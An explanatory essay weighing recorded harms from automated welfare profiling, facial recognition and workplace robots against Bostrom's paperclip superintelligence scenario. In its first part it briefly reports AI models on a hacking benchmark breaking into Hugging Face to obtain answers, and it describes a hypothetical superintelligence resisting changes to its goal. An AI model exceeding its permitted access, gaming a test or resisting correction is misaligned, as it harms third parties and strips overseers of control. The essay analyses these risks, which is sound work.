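# Automated profiling, industrial accidents and the paperclip scenario as models of AI risk

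## The two accounts of how AI does harm

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what kind of harm to expect from it. Some reason from recorded harms, such as software that wrongly marks people as fraud suspects and automated machinery that injures workers. Others reason from what might happen if a system far more capable than any person pursued a goal that nobody meant to give it. The paperclip scenario is the best-known example.

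In 2021, fraud investigators in the Dutch city of Rotterdam investigated Pepita Ceelie, who is chronically ill and lives on benefits, because of a computer-generated risk score. According to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), she had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday, and the investigators took more than five months to close the case. Neither this investigation nor an earlier one in 2015 found any wrongdoing.

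The paperclip story comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A well-meaning team of programmers builds a superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. They make a mistake in designing its goals, and its top goal turns out to be making paperclips. The machine resists every attempt to change that goal and converts first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Paperclips are only an example of a goal that leaves out everything people care about.

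On the present-harms account, cases like Ceelie's are the best guide to the harm AI will do. The damage comes from fallible systems that institutions trust too much, and it falls on people who can do little about it. Larger disasters are also possible, but they are more likely to come from a flawed system in a critical role than from a highly capable one pursuing its own goals.

On the resource-capture account, the worst harm would come from a system whose goal differed slightly or wildly from the intended one, and which was so good at reaching goals that nobody could stop it. More resources and less interference help with almost any goal, so the system could push people aside without malice. People who hold this view can accept what happened to Ceelie, but they deny that we can learn much from it about machines that do not exist yet.

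### Scores, agents and goals

Rotterdam's software was a machine-learning model, a mathematical formula whose internal numbers a computer adjusts until the formula fits past examples. Its examples were 12,707 earlier investigations of benefit recipients. The model used 315 facts and judgments about a person to produce a score between 0 and 1.

Journalists obtained the model from the city and rebuilt it, so Ceelie could see how details about her changed her score. It began at 0.3483, the value for an imaginary person with average answers. Entering that she had no plan for finding work raised it to 0.4174, and her 20 years in the same home lowered it to 0.3891. Living outside the centre raised it above 0.4 again. When she changed the sex from male to female, it rose to 0.5123. After further details, including an adult son and a divorce, it reached 0.643, which the city's system classed as high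 risk.

A score harms people only when someone acts on it, and an office needs a threshold to decide when to act. Rotterdam set its threshold by rank. *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's public register of official software, the Algorithm Register, explains that the city decided each year how many people to invite and then called in those with the highest scores, leaving out some it had recently examined. The city had about 30,000 recipients and investigated around a thousand a year because the model flagged them. A threshold of this kind always produces suspects, so the model would have flagged about a thousand people even if every recipient had been honest.

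A high score also does not prove an irregularity. Taken at face value, 0.643 means that of 100 people with Ceelie's record, about 64 would turn out to have an irregularity and 36 would not. An "irregularity" is any payment that did not match the person's situation, including honest mistakes. The city defends the system on the grounds that the model only chose whom to interview and an employee decided every case. It is doubtful that the scores were even as accurate as their face value implies. Lighthouse Reports (2023), the newsroom that investigated the system with WIRED magazine, quotes the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, who described the system's output as essentially "random guessing".

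Bostrom's machine is an AI agent, not a scoring model. A scoring model only produces a number, and the staff who receive it could in principle refuse to act on it. An agent carries out a task through a series of actions. It runs code or opens a website, uses the result to choose its next action, and continues until the task is done or someone stops it. It can therefore do harm without any person acting on its output, and in ways its designers may not have foreseen.

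The agent's goal therefore matters. An AI system has a goal if its actions steer towards some outcome, and steer back when something gets in the way. This does not imply that it has feelings or wishes. A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook survey of the field, distinguishes misalignment from misuse, where a person sets out to do harm and the AI may work exactly as designed. It also distinguishes misalignment from what it calls systemic risks, which emerge as AI spreads through an economy or a political system, without any single machine behaving badly.

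An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, from which no later generation could recover. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allow recovery, such as the Black Death.

### Three distinctions

The timing, scale and cause of harm from AI are separate matters, and real cases combine them in many ways. Yet people arguing about AI risk often treat present harm, small harm and accidents as one idea, and future harm, enormous harm and a machine with the wrong goal as another.

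The present-harms account allows for large harms. In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of childcare benefit fraud after using a machine-learning system to look for wrongdoing, and the government resigned over this in January 2021. Modest technology could conceivably do much worse. One of the clearest statements of the account is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, in which the AI researchers Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the example of AI inside an autonomous nuclear strike system, where unexpected behaviour could kill millions. They think such a disaster is more likely to come from a flawed, not very intelligent system.

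The two accounts differ on what causes the harm. In an accident, a system or the people around it fail at what they were trying to do. For example, a sensor misreads, an operator misunderstands an alarm, or two safeguards cancel each other out. With an unintended goal, the system does harm by succeeding at that goal. Greater competence generally makes accidents rarer, but it makes a system with the wrong goal more dangerous.

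One event can have both causes. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing on a hacking benchmark had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, to get the answers. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models were "hyperfocused" on a solution and went to extremes for "a rather narrow testing goal", which is how people describe unintended goals. The title of a think tank commentary, the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that the structure of a complex, tightly coupled system makes inevitable. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, blames the company's neglect of basic engineering practices, which Khlaaf believes would have prevented the incident, rather than the models' aims or the system's structure.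 These explanations differ more in emphasis than in substance, since a system can pursue the wrong goal and also be poorly contained.

In Ceelie's case, the model ranked people by their resemblance to earlier cases, as its designers intended, and the city acted on the ranking. This does not fit neatly under either cause, because nothing malfunctioned and the model had no plan. The present-harms account has to cover harm by design and policy as well as by malfunction.

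### What would make one account better

Both accounts are models in the everyday sense of simplified pictures that people use to predict what will happen. The better model is the one that leads people to more accurate predictions and to precautions that would work. This doesn't depend on which harm matters more. Someone could think extinction is incomparably worse than a wrongful fraud investigation and still think the record of wrongful investigations is a better basis for prediction.

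There is some evidence that the quarrel really is about prediction. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions on AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Among 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The opposing speakers rarely differed over current facts; they parted over forecasts and over what causes what. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agree about the present state of the technology and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, and optimists and pessimists do not line up exactly with the two accounts (a critic of automated profiling may be gloomy about AI and unmoved by paperclips).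 Still, the finding suggests that it is worth asking separately what each account gets right. Six questions cover most of the ground:

1. Does the account predict the mechanism? The present-harms account leads one to expect errors that an institution fails to catch. The resource-capture account leads one to expect competent action in the wrong direction, with a grab for access or resources along the way.
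2. Does it predict the frequency, meaning how often harm of a given kind occurs among all the occasions when it could?
3. Does it predict the severity, including the worst case as well as the typical one?
4. Does it predict the victims? Welfare claimants and machine operators are exposed in ways that the buyers of the software are not. A machine that nobody could stop would endanger its own makers along with everyone else.
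5. Does it predict the warning signs? For one account these are complaints, failed audits and injury reports; for the other, agents that slip past their controls during tests.
6. Does it point to measures that would help? A right of appeal would have been of use to Ceelie and would be of none against Bostrom's machine.

The account that better predicts how often AI does harm may not be the better guide to how severe the harm could be. A town's record of kitchen fires is an excellent guide to how many fires there will be next year but a poor guide to whether the refinery will explode. The refinery's blueprints are more useful for judging the risk of an explosion than for predicting the number of fires. Frequency and severity differ most as measures because people usually combine them by multiplying the chance of each outcome by its size and adding up the results, so a rare outcome of vast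 size can outweigh thousands of common ones. Richards and colleagues distrust that sum when the chance is a guess and the size has no limit. Bostrom used similar reasoning in 2003 when he wrote that superintelligence deserved serious thought even from people who saw only a small probability of its arriving soon.

Nobody could check a prediction of extinction after the event, so much depends on the warning signs. The two sides are closer here than their tone suggests, since Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI very unlikely but not impossible. They name "checkpoints" that people would see before it became a realistic threat, such as a fully automated supply chain from mine to chip factory or machine control of weapons of mass destruction. Until then, they argue, AI depends on people for its power and parts. Bostrom doubts that there would be time to notice. He thinks the step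 from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, and he warns against predicting the emergence of superintelligence by extrapolating from earlier technologies. If he is right about extrapolation, even a long and accurate record of past harms would be the wrong set of cases to consult.

### The dispute since 2003

From the start, Bostrom's abstract separated the ethics of superintelligence from "any ethical problems arising in current automation and information systems". He concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care. Worry about superintelligence reached a wide public in 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking and leading AI researchers issued their own warning, according to the think tank Brookings. Much of the criticism that followed in the middle of the decade resembled the headline of Innovation Toronto's *Techies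 do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, which added that there were "other ethical worries". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause giant AI experiments. Two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Richards and colleagues wrote their essay in reply. Two texts of 2025, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restated the case for alarm. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that both rest on the same chain of intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment, and disputed it. Incidents involving AI agents followed in 2026. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported the Hugging Face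 break-in on July 22, and within a week Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that the real danger was self-serving hype, which steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives", according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). Governments have meanwhile continued to favour the older kind of system. Rotterdam gave up its risk score in early 2022, but in November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model to pick out benefit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

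## Automated profiling and how a score becomes a harm

British officials will still decide every claim that the new model flags for review. This matters a lot in European law, because it distinguishes profiling a person from making an automated decision about them.

Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines profiling. *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shortens the definition to any automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone. Typical uses are to analyse or predict a person's work performance, economic situation, health, reliability or movements. Processing can count as profiling without machine learning, and even if nothing happens to the person afterwards. Rotterdam therefore profiled everyone its model scored, including the people the city never called in.

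Article 22 gives people a right to be spared decisions that rest solely on automated processing, such as profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them about as seriously, according to GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR*. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that lays down safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision, according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. A benefits office would normally rely on the exception for laws, so its claimants' protection depends on the safeguards in that particular law.

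The word "solely" looks like a large loophole, since an office could have an employee sign whatever the computer proposed. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed it in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scored people on how likely they were to repay. Lenders then decided whether to lend. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling weakens Rotterdam's defence that an employee decided every case, because the ranking largely determined who had to come in for questioning. However, a court might not regard an interview as a significant enough effect.

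Britain has since rewritten Article 22. Its version, *Automated individual decision-making*, counts a decision as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in taking it. In the EU, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to make automated decisions easier. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, described the proposal as a move away from a general ban. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a later draft from the member states' governments appeared to drop the change. The governments agreed their position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament must also agree before the law changes, so the original article still applies in the EU.

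### From data to appeal

Several steps lie between personal data and a harm. An office collects data, attaches labels to past cases, builds a model or writes a rule, calculates a score, sets a threshold, acts on the people who score above it and hears their appeals. An error can enter at any step, and a later step can correct it or make it much more harmful.

Agencies usually build profiles from data that other people recorded for other purposes, such as tax records or caseworkers' notes. These may be out of date or leave out relevant facts. The Dutch tax administration, for instance, kept a register of fraud signals called the FSV, which drew on its own files, other authorities and third parties. According to FPF, the Dutch data protection authority found that the register had no legal basis and that its purpose was not defined well enough.

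Labels are the answers a system learns from, such as whether an earlier investigation found an irregularity. Rotterdam's labels mixed fraud with honest mistakes, so they were at best a proxy for dishonesty. Labels also exist only for people whom somebody chose to investigate. If inspectors checked Dutch-born recipients at random but foreign-born ones only after a tip-off, the foreign-born group would show more irregularities per investigation even if both groups were equally honest. The model would then associate being foreign-born with irregularities, although the difference came from how inspectors chose whom to check.

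A learned model places a person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group did. The Court of Justice described SCHUFA's score this way. A forecast that is right about the group can still be wrong about many of its members. A rule that people write themselves can fail because the formula is false or because the programmers code it wrongly. In Arkansas, software that allocated home care cut 20 hours a week from the help given to Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. A long court case uncovered errors in the software, and Dobbs got the hours back.

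Expressing the result as a precise score then hides these weaknesses. Lowering the threshold for investigation catches more cheats but also flags more honest people. Offices often avoid weighing missed cheats against wrongly flagged people and instead fix how many people to investigate, as Rotterdam did.

The size of the harm depends largely on what the office does next. The same wrong score can lead to an hour's interview or the loss of a year's income. An official who reads the file with an open mind may catch the error, but one who assumes the person is probably cheating may find confirmation in it.

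Appeal is the last chance to correct a decision, and it only works for people who learn of it, understand the reasons and still have the evidence. In February 2025, the Court of Justice strengthened people's right to know the reasons. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of a credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that people in this position have a right to meaningful information about the logic of the decision, including the procedures and principles behind the score.

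### When most of the suspects are honest

A system can look accurate even when most of the people it flags are innocent. This happens when the base rate, the share of the population that cheats, is low.

Take 1,000,000 claimants, of whom 1% cheat. The system catches 80% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
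| Honest people | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 57,500 | 942,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 57,500 people the system flags, 8,000 (14%) cheated and the other 86% did nothing wrong. This happens because honest people outnumber cheats by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more suspects than catching most of the cheats. If 10% of claimants cheated, 64% of the people the same system flagged would be guilty. When only 1% cheat, the system would have to flag fewer than about 0.8% of honest people for even half its suspects to be guilty.

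Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here. The system classifies 94.85% of people correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would classify 99% correctly.

The flag is still useful. A flagged person is 14 times as likely to have cheated as a claimant picked at random, so an agency with few investigators could reasonably start with the flagged claimants. But a flag justifies only an investigation. If investigators examine all 57,500 files competently and the agency has to prove its case, the 49,500 honest people lose time and worry about the outcome, but they keep their money.

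Now suppose the agency reverses the burden of proof, so that anyone who cannot disprove the suspicion owes the money. If 30% of the honest people fail to disprove it, because they have thrown away old payslips, moved house or cannot make sense of the letter, the agency imposes debts on 14,850 honest people. Even if all 8,000 cheats also fail, 65% of the debts are wrong. In this example, most debts fall on honest people once more than about one in six of them cannot clear themselves.

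The agency's own statistics would conceal this, because they would show 22,850 "confirmed" cases among 57,500 suspects, a success rate of 40% instead of 14%. If the agency used those cases as labels to train its next model, the model would learn to flag people who have trouble answering letters.

### Four cases

Australia's government reversed the burden of proof in this way between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme known as Robodebt. The welfare agency compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the agency had only the yearly figure, its software divided that figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

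Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then lose the job and correctly report no earnings while on benefits. The software would assume earnings of A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights without work, and calculate a debt. Averaging is safe only for people with steady earnings, which people who go on and off benefits seldom have. The agency then asked recipients to prove the figure wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before. Staff had earlier checked about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand, while the automated scheme reached about 20,000 a week.

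In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission in 2023 heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the agency told them they owed money. The government cancelled or refunded the debts and paid A$112 million in a first settlement. A court approved a second in June 2026, bringing the cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people are to share the compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, and parliament exempted it from tax in September. The money came as much as a decade after the first debt notices. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder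 goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reported that the firm that financed the lawsuit was still disputing its own share in August.

Robodebt used simple division, not machine learning, so one can fairly object that it belongs in a history of bad administration rather than an account of AI. The European Commission's *Recital 12*, from the EU's AI Act, supports this objection. It excludes systems that only execute rules written by people and treats the ability to infer as the defining feature of an AI system. In practice the boundary is unclear. The Commission's guidelines on it contain contradictions about rule-based systems, according to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025).

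The objection is partly right. Robodebt is evidence about what institutions do with automated output, but not about how often learned models err or what more capable systems will do. The reversed burden of proof, the missing human check and the jump from thousands of cases a year to thousands a week would have worked the same way with a learned model in place of the division sum. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal helps to show whether the same thing happens with machine learning in practice.

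From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that a non-Dutch nationality raised the score, and that the officials received no explanation for a high score. Many parents who had made small mistakes in their paperwork, such as a missing signature, then had to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros.

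The model was not the only cause of the harm. Officials also selected whole groups of parents for investigation without it, because they suspected the parents' childminding agencies. The authorities read the law so strictly that a small error cancelled the entire benefit, and the highest administrative court upheld this reading until 2019. A better model would have sent fewer innocent parents into this process, but the process would still have ruined some of them.

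The state now recognises some 40,000 parents as victims, roughly double the early count of more than 20,000 wrongly accused families. Each is entitled to at least €30,000 and the cancellation of certain debts. The compensation programme was still running in 2025, and some people have had to sue to get into the queue. In one case concerning the FSV, the Council of State held that a person could go to court to challenge a ministry letter refusing compensation.

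In October 2013, the unemployment agency in the US state of Michigan began using software called MiDAS both to accuse claimants of fraud and to decide whether they had committed it. MiDAS looked for mismatches between the records of claimants and employers. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state took it from wages and tax refunds.

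The agency later reviewed the fraud findings issued up to August 2015. It found that 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. That comes to about 44,000 false findings in less than two years. The state refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that victims could also sue for damages, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million that year.

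While the other three systems predict conduct, face recognition compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a database and ranks the faces by similarity. One face always ranks first, even if the culprit is not in the database. The base-rate problem is extreme here because there is at most one right answer among millions. If the software wrongly matches one innocent face in 100,000, a search of ten million pictures produces about 100 false matches.

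Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a blurry still from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photograph. The police then put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. Because the software had already picked someone who resembled the man in the video, the line-up mostly repeated that comparison, though it looked like independent confirmation.

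By January 2025, the Washington Post had found at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, most of them of Black people. That is far fewer than in the other three cases, but it is certainly an undercount, since police often do not tell defendants they used the software. Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in 2024 and agreed not to arrest anyone or conduct a line-up based on a match alone. These rules limit what police can do after the software produces a score, and would be useful even if the software improved a great deal.

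### The comparison with human officials

Human officials also make mistakes and discriminate. If software wrongly accuses 5% of honest people and the officials it replaced accused 10%, switching it off would do harm. In *Predicted benefits, proven harms*, the sociologist of computing Dan McQuillan (2023) disputes the premise of such comparisons. He argues that AI's social benefits are still speculative while its harms have been empirically demonstrated, and that automation intensifies cruelties already present in bureaucracies.

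That goes too far as a general claim. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied New York judges' decisions about which defendants to jail before trial. They estimated that an algorithm choosing by predicted risk could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% without raising the rate at which released defendants missed court or reoffended. This was a simulation on past cases, and real judges might have ignored or misused the algorithm's advice. But the potential benefit is large, and most of it would go to people like those McQuillan wants to protect.

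The right comparison for an automated profiling system is the best process the same institution could realistically run for the same money. That is sometimes a trained caseworker and sometimes random selection, which at least spreads the burden of investigation evenly. The comparison should include how many errors each process makes, who suffers from them and how quickly someone notices them. A software fault affects everyone in the same position at once, whereas a prejudiced official harms the people on one caseload. But the software fault also leaves a record that an auditor can test.

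MiDAS findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as those the computer made alone. The two sets of cases may have differed in difficulty, so the gap is only a rough measure of what people added. The findings that involved staff were still wrong 44% of the time, a dreadful error rate and a reason to doubt the reassurance that "a human makes the final decision".

Amsterdam set out to build a fair model, called Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the result in 2025. The model used 15 characteristics, excluding nationality and gender, and learned from about 3,400 earlier investigations. In tests, the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals. The team then gave the training cases different weights, and the gap in the tests largely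 disappeared.

In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 live applications. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the ones worth investigating. The city abandoned the model that November.

One pilot of this size cannot show whether a fair model is possible, but it suggests that removing a bias from old data does not guarantee fairness among new applicants, even when a capable team tries hard. The pilot did succeed in another respect, because the city compared the model with its own staff before relying on it and stopped when it found no advantage, which neither Australia nor Michigan did.

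### Hiring and health insurance

Recent American lawsuits concern private companies, and the people affected often do not know that software was involved. Derek Mobley, who is over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and got none of them. He claims that the software discriminates by age, among other things. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40 across the country. The judge has not found that the software discriminated, and Workday denies that it did. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. The ruling matters because many employers can use one vendor's software to score the same person, so any bias in it could affect more of that person's applications than a single recruiter's bias would.

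In a Minnesota lawsuit, the families of deceased patients accuse the insurer UnitedHealth of using estimates from a tool called nH Predict to cut off payment for care, against doctors' advice. The tool estimates how long an elderly patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth says that it does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families continue to argue that the company broke its contractual promise to have clinical staff make decisions.

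The families allege that more than 90% of appealed denials are overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Even if both figures are right, the tool's error rate could be far below 90%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The low appeal rate is more troubling, because it means a company can lose nearly every appeal and still save money by denying care.

### What the EU AI Act bans and regulates

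The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a few kinds of profiling and regulates many others as "high-risk". The ban on social scoring has applied since February 2, 2025. It covers AI that evaluates people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. The ban still applies when a human is involved in the decision, if the score plays a large enough part in it.

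Some welfare models fall within the social-scoring ban. The Commission's guidelines give the example of an agency that estimates fraud risk from a spouse's nationality, an internet connection or social media activity. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives a similar example with ethnic origin and skin colour as the inputs. Detecting fraud from relevant data for a clearly defined purpose remains legal. A related ban on predicting crime applies only to assessments of individuals based solely on profiling or personality. FPF noted that no authority had yet announced any enforcement of the social-scoring ban.

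High-risk systems include AI that screens job applicants, prices life and health insurance, assesses visa applications or helps decide on public benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services* also includes systems that flag benefit applications for a human to investigate, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. The obligations include good-quality data, activity logs, documentation and human oversight.

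Those obligations were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in writing the technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the European Commission, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment and migration, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Public authorities have until August 2030 for certain older systems, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*. The amending regulation also allows more organisations to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias where strictly necessary. Without such data, an office may be unable to tell whether its model treats a minority worse.

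The Act would apply differently across the four cases. The Commission's guidelines cite the Dutch childcare scandal to explain the social-scoring ban, and a similar model that used nationality and low income would probably be illegal today. A face search like the one that led police to Robert Williams would be high-risk but lawful, because the ban on police face recognition covers live identification in public places and the search took place after the theft. The Act would not cover Robodebt, because people wrote its rule, and it might not cover MiDAS either, but Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated decisions whether or not people wrote the rules. The Commission also does not count software that handles health insurance claims as high-risk under the insurance category, though it accepts that the outcome might affect patients' use of their cover. A private insurer in Europe could therefore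 use a tool like nH Predict to manage claims without meeting the high-risk rules for insurance pricing.

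## Injuries and deaths from robots, warehouses and driverless vehicles

A wrong score harms people when an office acts on it, but robots and vehicles can injure people directly. Employers, insurers and the police all record these injuries, so they are better documented than wrongful suspicion. The records are still incomplete because few of the forms have a box for "robot", and they cannot show how many people the same machines kept out of danger.

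### How robots injure people

Most factory robots are fixed arms that weld, press or move parts by repeating a program. Many cannot detect a person, so factories put them in a cage with a gate or light beam that stops the arm when someone enters. This works well during normal production, but workers are in danger when they have to go inside to clear a jammed part or clean a sensor.

The first robot-related death in the United States was in 1979, at a car plant. A robot arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found the victim for 30 minutes. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes several later deaths. One worker was on top of a robot, looking for maintenance tools, when the moulding machine began its next cycle. Another was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed the worker.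 *Robotics*, a page by the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, lists a case in which a robot pinned a worker against a steel safety pole during maintenance.

In each of these cases the robot still had power. The standard precaution is lockout, which means switching off the power and locking the switch until the job is finished. Workers may skip it because a shutdown takes time, and some jobs, such as testing a new program, need the power on. A robot that is waiting for a signal can also look the same as one that is off. OSHA's technical manual groups robot accidents into collisions, unexpected movements, component malfunctions and unpredicted program changes, according to the trade magazine EHS Today. An unexpected movement may be one that the program specified but the person in the robot's way did not anticipate.

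Collaborative robots, or cobots, work beside people without a cage. They need to move gently or stop on contact, and the danger depends heavily on the tool they hold. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes German Aerospace Center tests of a lightweight arm on lamb tissue and artificial skin, sometimes with a sharp tool such as a screwdriver or knife. With collision detection off, the robot caused deep wounds.

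Mobile robots carry goods around warehouses and factories. They can hit people or run over their feet, and they affect workers indirectly by changing the pace and variety of the job. A humanoid robot that balances on two legs may fall over if it loses power, so an emergency stop can itself hurt someone. There is little injury data on humanoids yet, since the main studies of robot injuries end in 2022 or earlier. Driverless vehicles operate on public roads, where they cannot be fenced off from people, and those at risk include children and cyclists with no safety training.

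### Counting robot injuries

Layne, of NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, searched the descriptions in a national census of deaths at work for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each case. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses the reports that employers must send to OSHA after severe injuries such as amputations. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) compiled the largest collection of less serious injuries for *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*. They searched injured workers' insurance claims, and three reviewers read each of 2,399 possible cases. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* gives figures for accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea.

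| Study | Place and period | What it counted | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US, 1992–2017 | Deaths | 41 | 1.6 on average |
| Sanders and colleagues | US, 2015–2022 | Accidents with severe injuries | 77 | 10 on average |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | Compensation claims | 1,076 | 29 to 90 |
| *Critical Hazard Factors* | South Korea, 2009–2019 | Accidents that injured operators | 369 | 27 to 49 |

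Robots play a part in fewer than two deaths a year on average in the United States, where more than 4,500 people die from injuries at work every year. The number hardly changed between the first half of Layne's period, with 19 deaths, and the second, with 22, although factories worldwide were installing about eight times as many robots a year by the end as at the start. The risk per robot therefore probably fell. Fixed robots accounted for 34 of the 41 deaths, and at least 24 deaths happened during maintenance.

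Fixed robots also caused most of the severe injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues recommend guards, as well as collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, since a system designed to detect a whole person may miss the part in danger.

The Ohio claims are mostly for milder injuries. In 85% of them the worker missed no more than seven days, while six permanently disabled workers accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total cost. The "robot-related" label is broad enough to include overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, which made up about a fifth of the claims. In at least 19% of claims, the robot had no power at the time. The study classes three-quarters of the claims as "collaborative" based on the kind of work, such as assembly or welding in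 a shared space, so the figure is not the share of injuries caused by cobots.

Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years, and claims with at least eight days off work fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may be one reason. They could not calculate injury rates because they had no reliable employee numbers for many firms. Ohio also lost many factory jobs in this period, which would have reduced claims even if the work had stayed just as dangerous.

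Temporary agency workers placed in factories made 98 of the Ohio claims. They often know the plant less well than permanent staff and have had less safety training. The total number of claims undercounts injuries, partly because most very large employers insure themselves and some injured workers never file a claim.

### Gross harm and net harm

These figures all measure gross harm, the injuries that involve robots. Net harm is the total harm with the robots minus what the total would have been without them. If robots have made people safer overall, net harm is negative, even if gross harm has risen.

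Suppose a plant with 1,000 workers installs robots, and its yearly injuries change as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robot injuries | 0 | 5 |
| Other injuries | 60 | 40 |
| All injuries | 60 | 45 |

If a plant had 60 injuries a year before it installed robots and 45 afterwards, including five caused by the robots, a newspaper could accurately report that robots now injure five people a year there, up from none. The company could also accurately report a 25% fall in injuries. If nothing else changed, the robots prevented 20 injuries a year and caused five, a net reduction of 15.

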